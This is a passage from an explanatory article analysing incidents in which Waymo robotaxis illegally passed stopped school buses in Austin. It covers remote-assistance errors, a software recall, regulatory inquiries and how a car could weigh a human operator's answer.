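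Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question. The NTSB doesn't make that connection or specify whether the car sent the question before or after the first three vehicles had passed.

The NTSB also gives no reason for the wrong answer. It doesn't report what the agent could see, how long they took, or whether they could have answered "can't tell". The agent may have trusted the car too much, had too much to do, seen a poor image, or pressed the wrong button. Nothing published so far favors one explanation over the others. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

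Markey's report raises two other possibilities that don't fit well: that the agent had no US driver's license, or that the connection was slow. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licenses work in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay from Waymo's US centers is about 150 milliseconds, too short to matter because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. An unusually long delay or a frozen picture could still have contributed.

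### Why the car didn't reject the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. It does, but the safeguard may have worked as designed. Waymo says its cars reject a path if following it would be unsafe in current conditions, as with the cyclist. If nobody was in the car's way in Austin, a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The agent answered a factual question incorrectly, and the car had sent that question because its own software hadn't settled the answer.

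Even so, a car that is unsure still has some evidence of its own. In an invented example, the software gives an 80 percent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5 percent

So the agent is probably right, but as with the claim that the medicine bottle was empty, that isn't enough when one mistake is much worse than the other. If illegally passing a school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should stay where it is. If a second agent independently answered "No" too, the chance of error would fall below 0.2 percent and the car could reasonably go. But two agents looking at the same blurred picture would not be independent, so the second answer would add much less evidence.

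Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an answer, so its cars may already make some calculation of this kind. An answer that lets a stopped car go needs stronger support than one that keeps it waiting. In Austin, the wrong "No" led a car that had correctly stopped to pass the bus illegally, much as a false correction can add an error to an accurate map. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car until the bus left.

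Because the car had already stopped, asking a remote assistant could do little for the students' safety and could mainly save time. Saving time has some value, since a car that waits in a traffic lane for no reason may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. But asking is more useful when a car is about to do something wrong, as long as the software recognizes that it might be.

The wording of the question may matter too, because "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking the questions separately would let the software compare each answer with its own observations. If the car had clearly recognized a school bus, it could then question an agent who said the vehicle wasn't one.

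### Cars that moved off by themselves

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin for months, and the company had already recalled its software because of it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, gives the cause. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A version that most cars received in September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

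Waymo linked this fault to 12 citations and no collisions, but the fault did put students in danger. According to Carrier Management (2025), the Austin school district described one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo's explanation doesn't involve a remote agent, and the recall report doesn't mention a request for help, but a car could still have sent one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and when each driverless car involved had requested help. It also asked for video of any assistance. Waymo's answers don't appear to be public. Most likely, the software fault alone caused these passings, and most or all of the cars moved off without requesting help.

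If so, they show the opposite weakness to the January incident, because the software reached a wrong conclusion with enough confidence to act on it. A system that requests help only when its confidence is low can't catch such errors, just as the drone display that showed its evidence only at low confidence couldn't help with them.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a Waymo car may request more context in an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". This should catch some confident mistakes, but only if the software detects the ambiguity.

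A fixed rule would avoid that problem, for example by requiring a car to check with an agent before passing any stopped school bus, however confident its software was that it could go. This would probably take little of the agents' time. Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If there were 5,000 and each took an agent 20 seconds, they would take 28 hours a week, about a quarter of one percent of the time that agents were on duty in February. The rule would still depend on the car recognizing the bus and the agent answering correctly, so it would work best if the car needed more than a single "No" before it could go.

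### After the software fix

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and in December it tested its software on the school district's buses. But by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, including the one on January 12, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students travel to and from school, and Waymo had refused.

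In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Investigators have published details of a request for help only for the January 12 incident, but there may have been other requests.

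It would also be useful to know whether Waymo's cars asked for help during their more recent trouble on freeways. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure. Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo itself gives confusing cones as an example of something a car might ask about. If these cars didn't ask, their software probably failed to detect that it was uncertain. If they did, the problem may have been the answers or how the software used them, which would need a different fix.

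### Waymo's record

Waymo has a reasonable case that its service as a whole is safe. According to the company's own figures, reported by Nusca, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. In Austin, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

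Waymo's remote agents have to pass a test for each type of request before they handle real ones. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have had more training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the program, including a visit of several days to one of the sites, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice.

But neither a good crash record nor an audit of procedures shows how often agents give wrong answers. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies, so the accuracy rate for all requests could be high even if agents did badly on the few that decide what a car does. The more useful figure is how often an agent answers "No" when a bus's signals are active and the car is waiting for the answer. Waymo logs every interaction and already trains agents with recordings of real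 events, so it could measure this by mixing such recordings into practice sessions without telling agents which ones to expect.

Waymo also reports that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, especially with a larger fleet, but schools were closed for part of that time, and an illegal pass leads to a citation only if someone notices it. The Austin bus had cameras on its stop arms, but a car that passes a bus that has none may leave no record outside Waymo's own logs.
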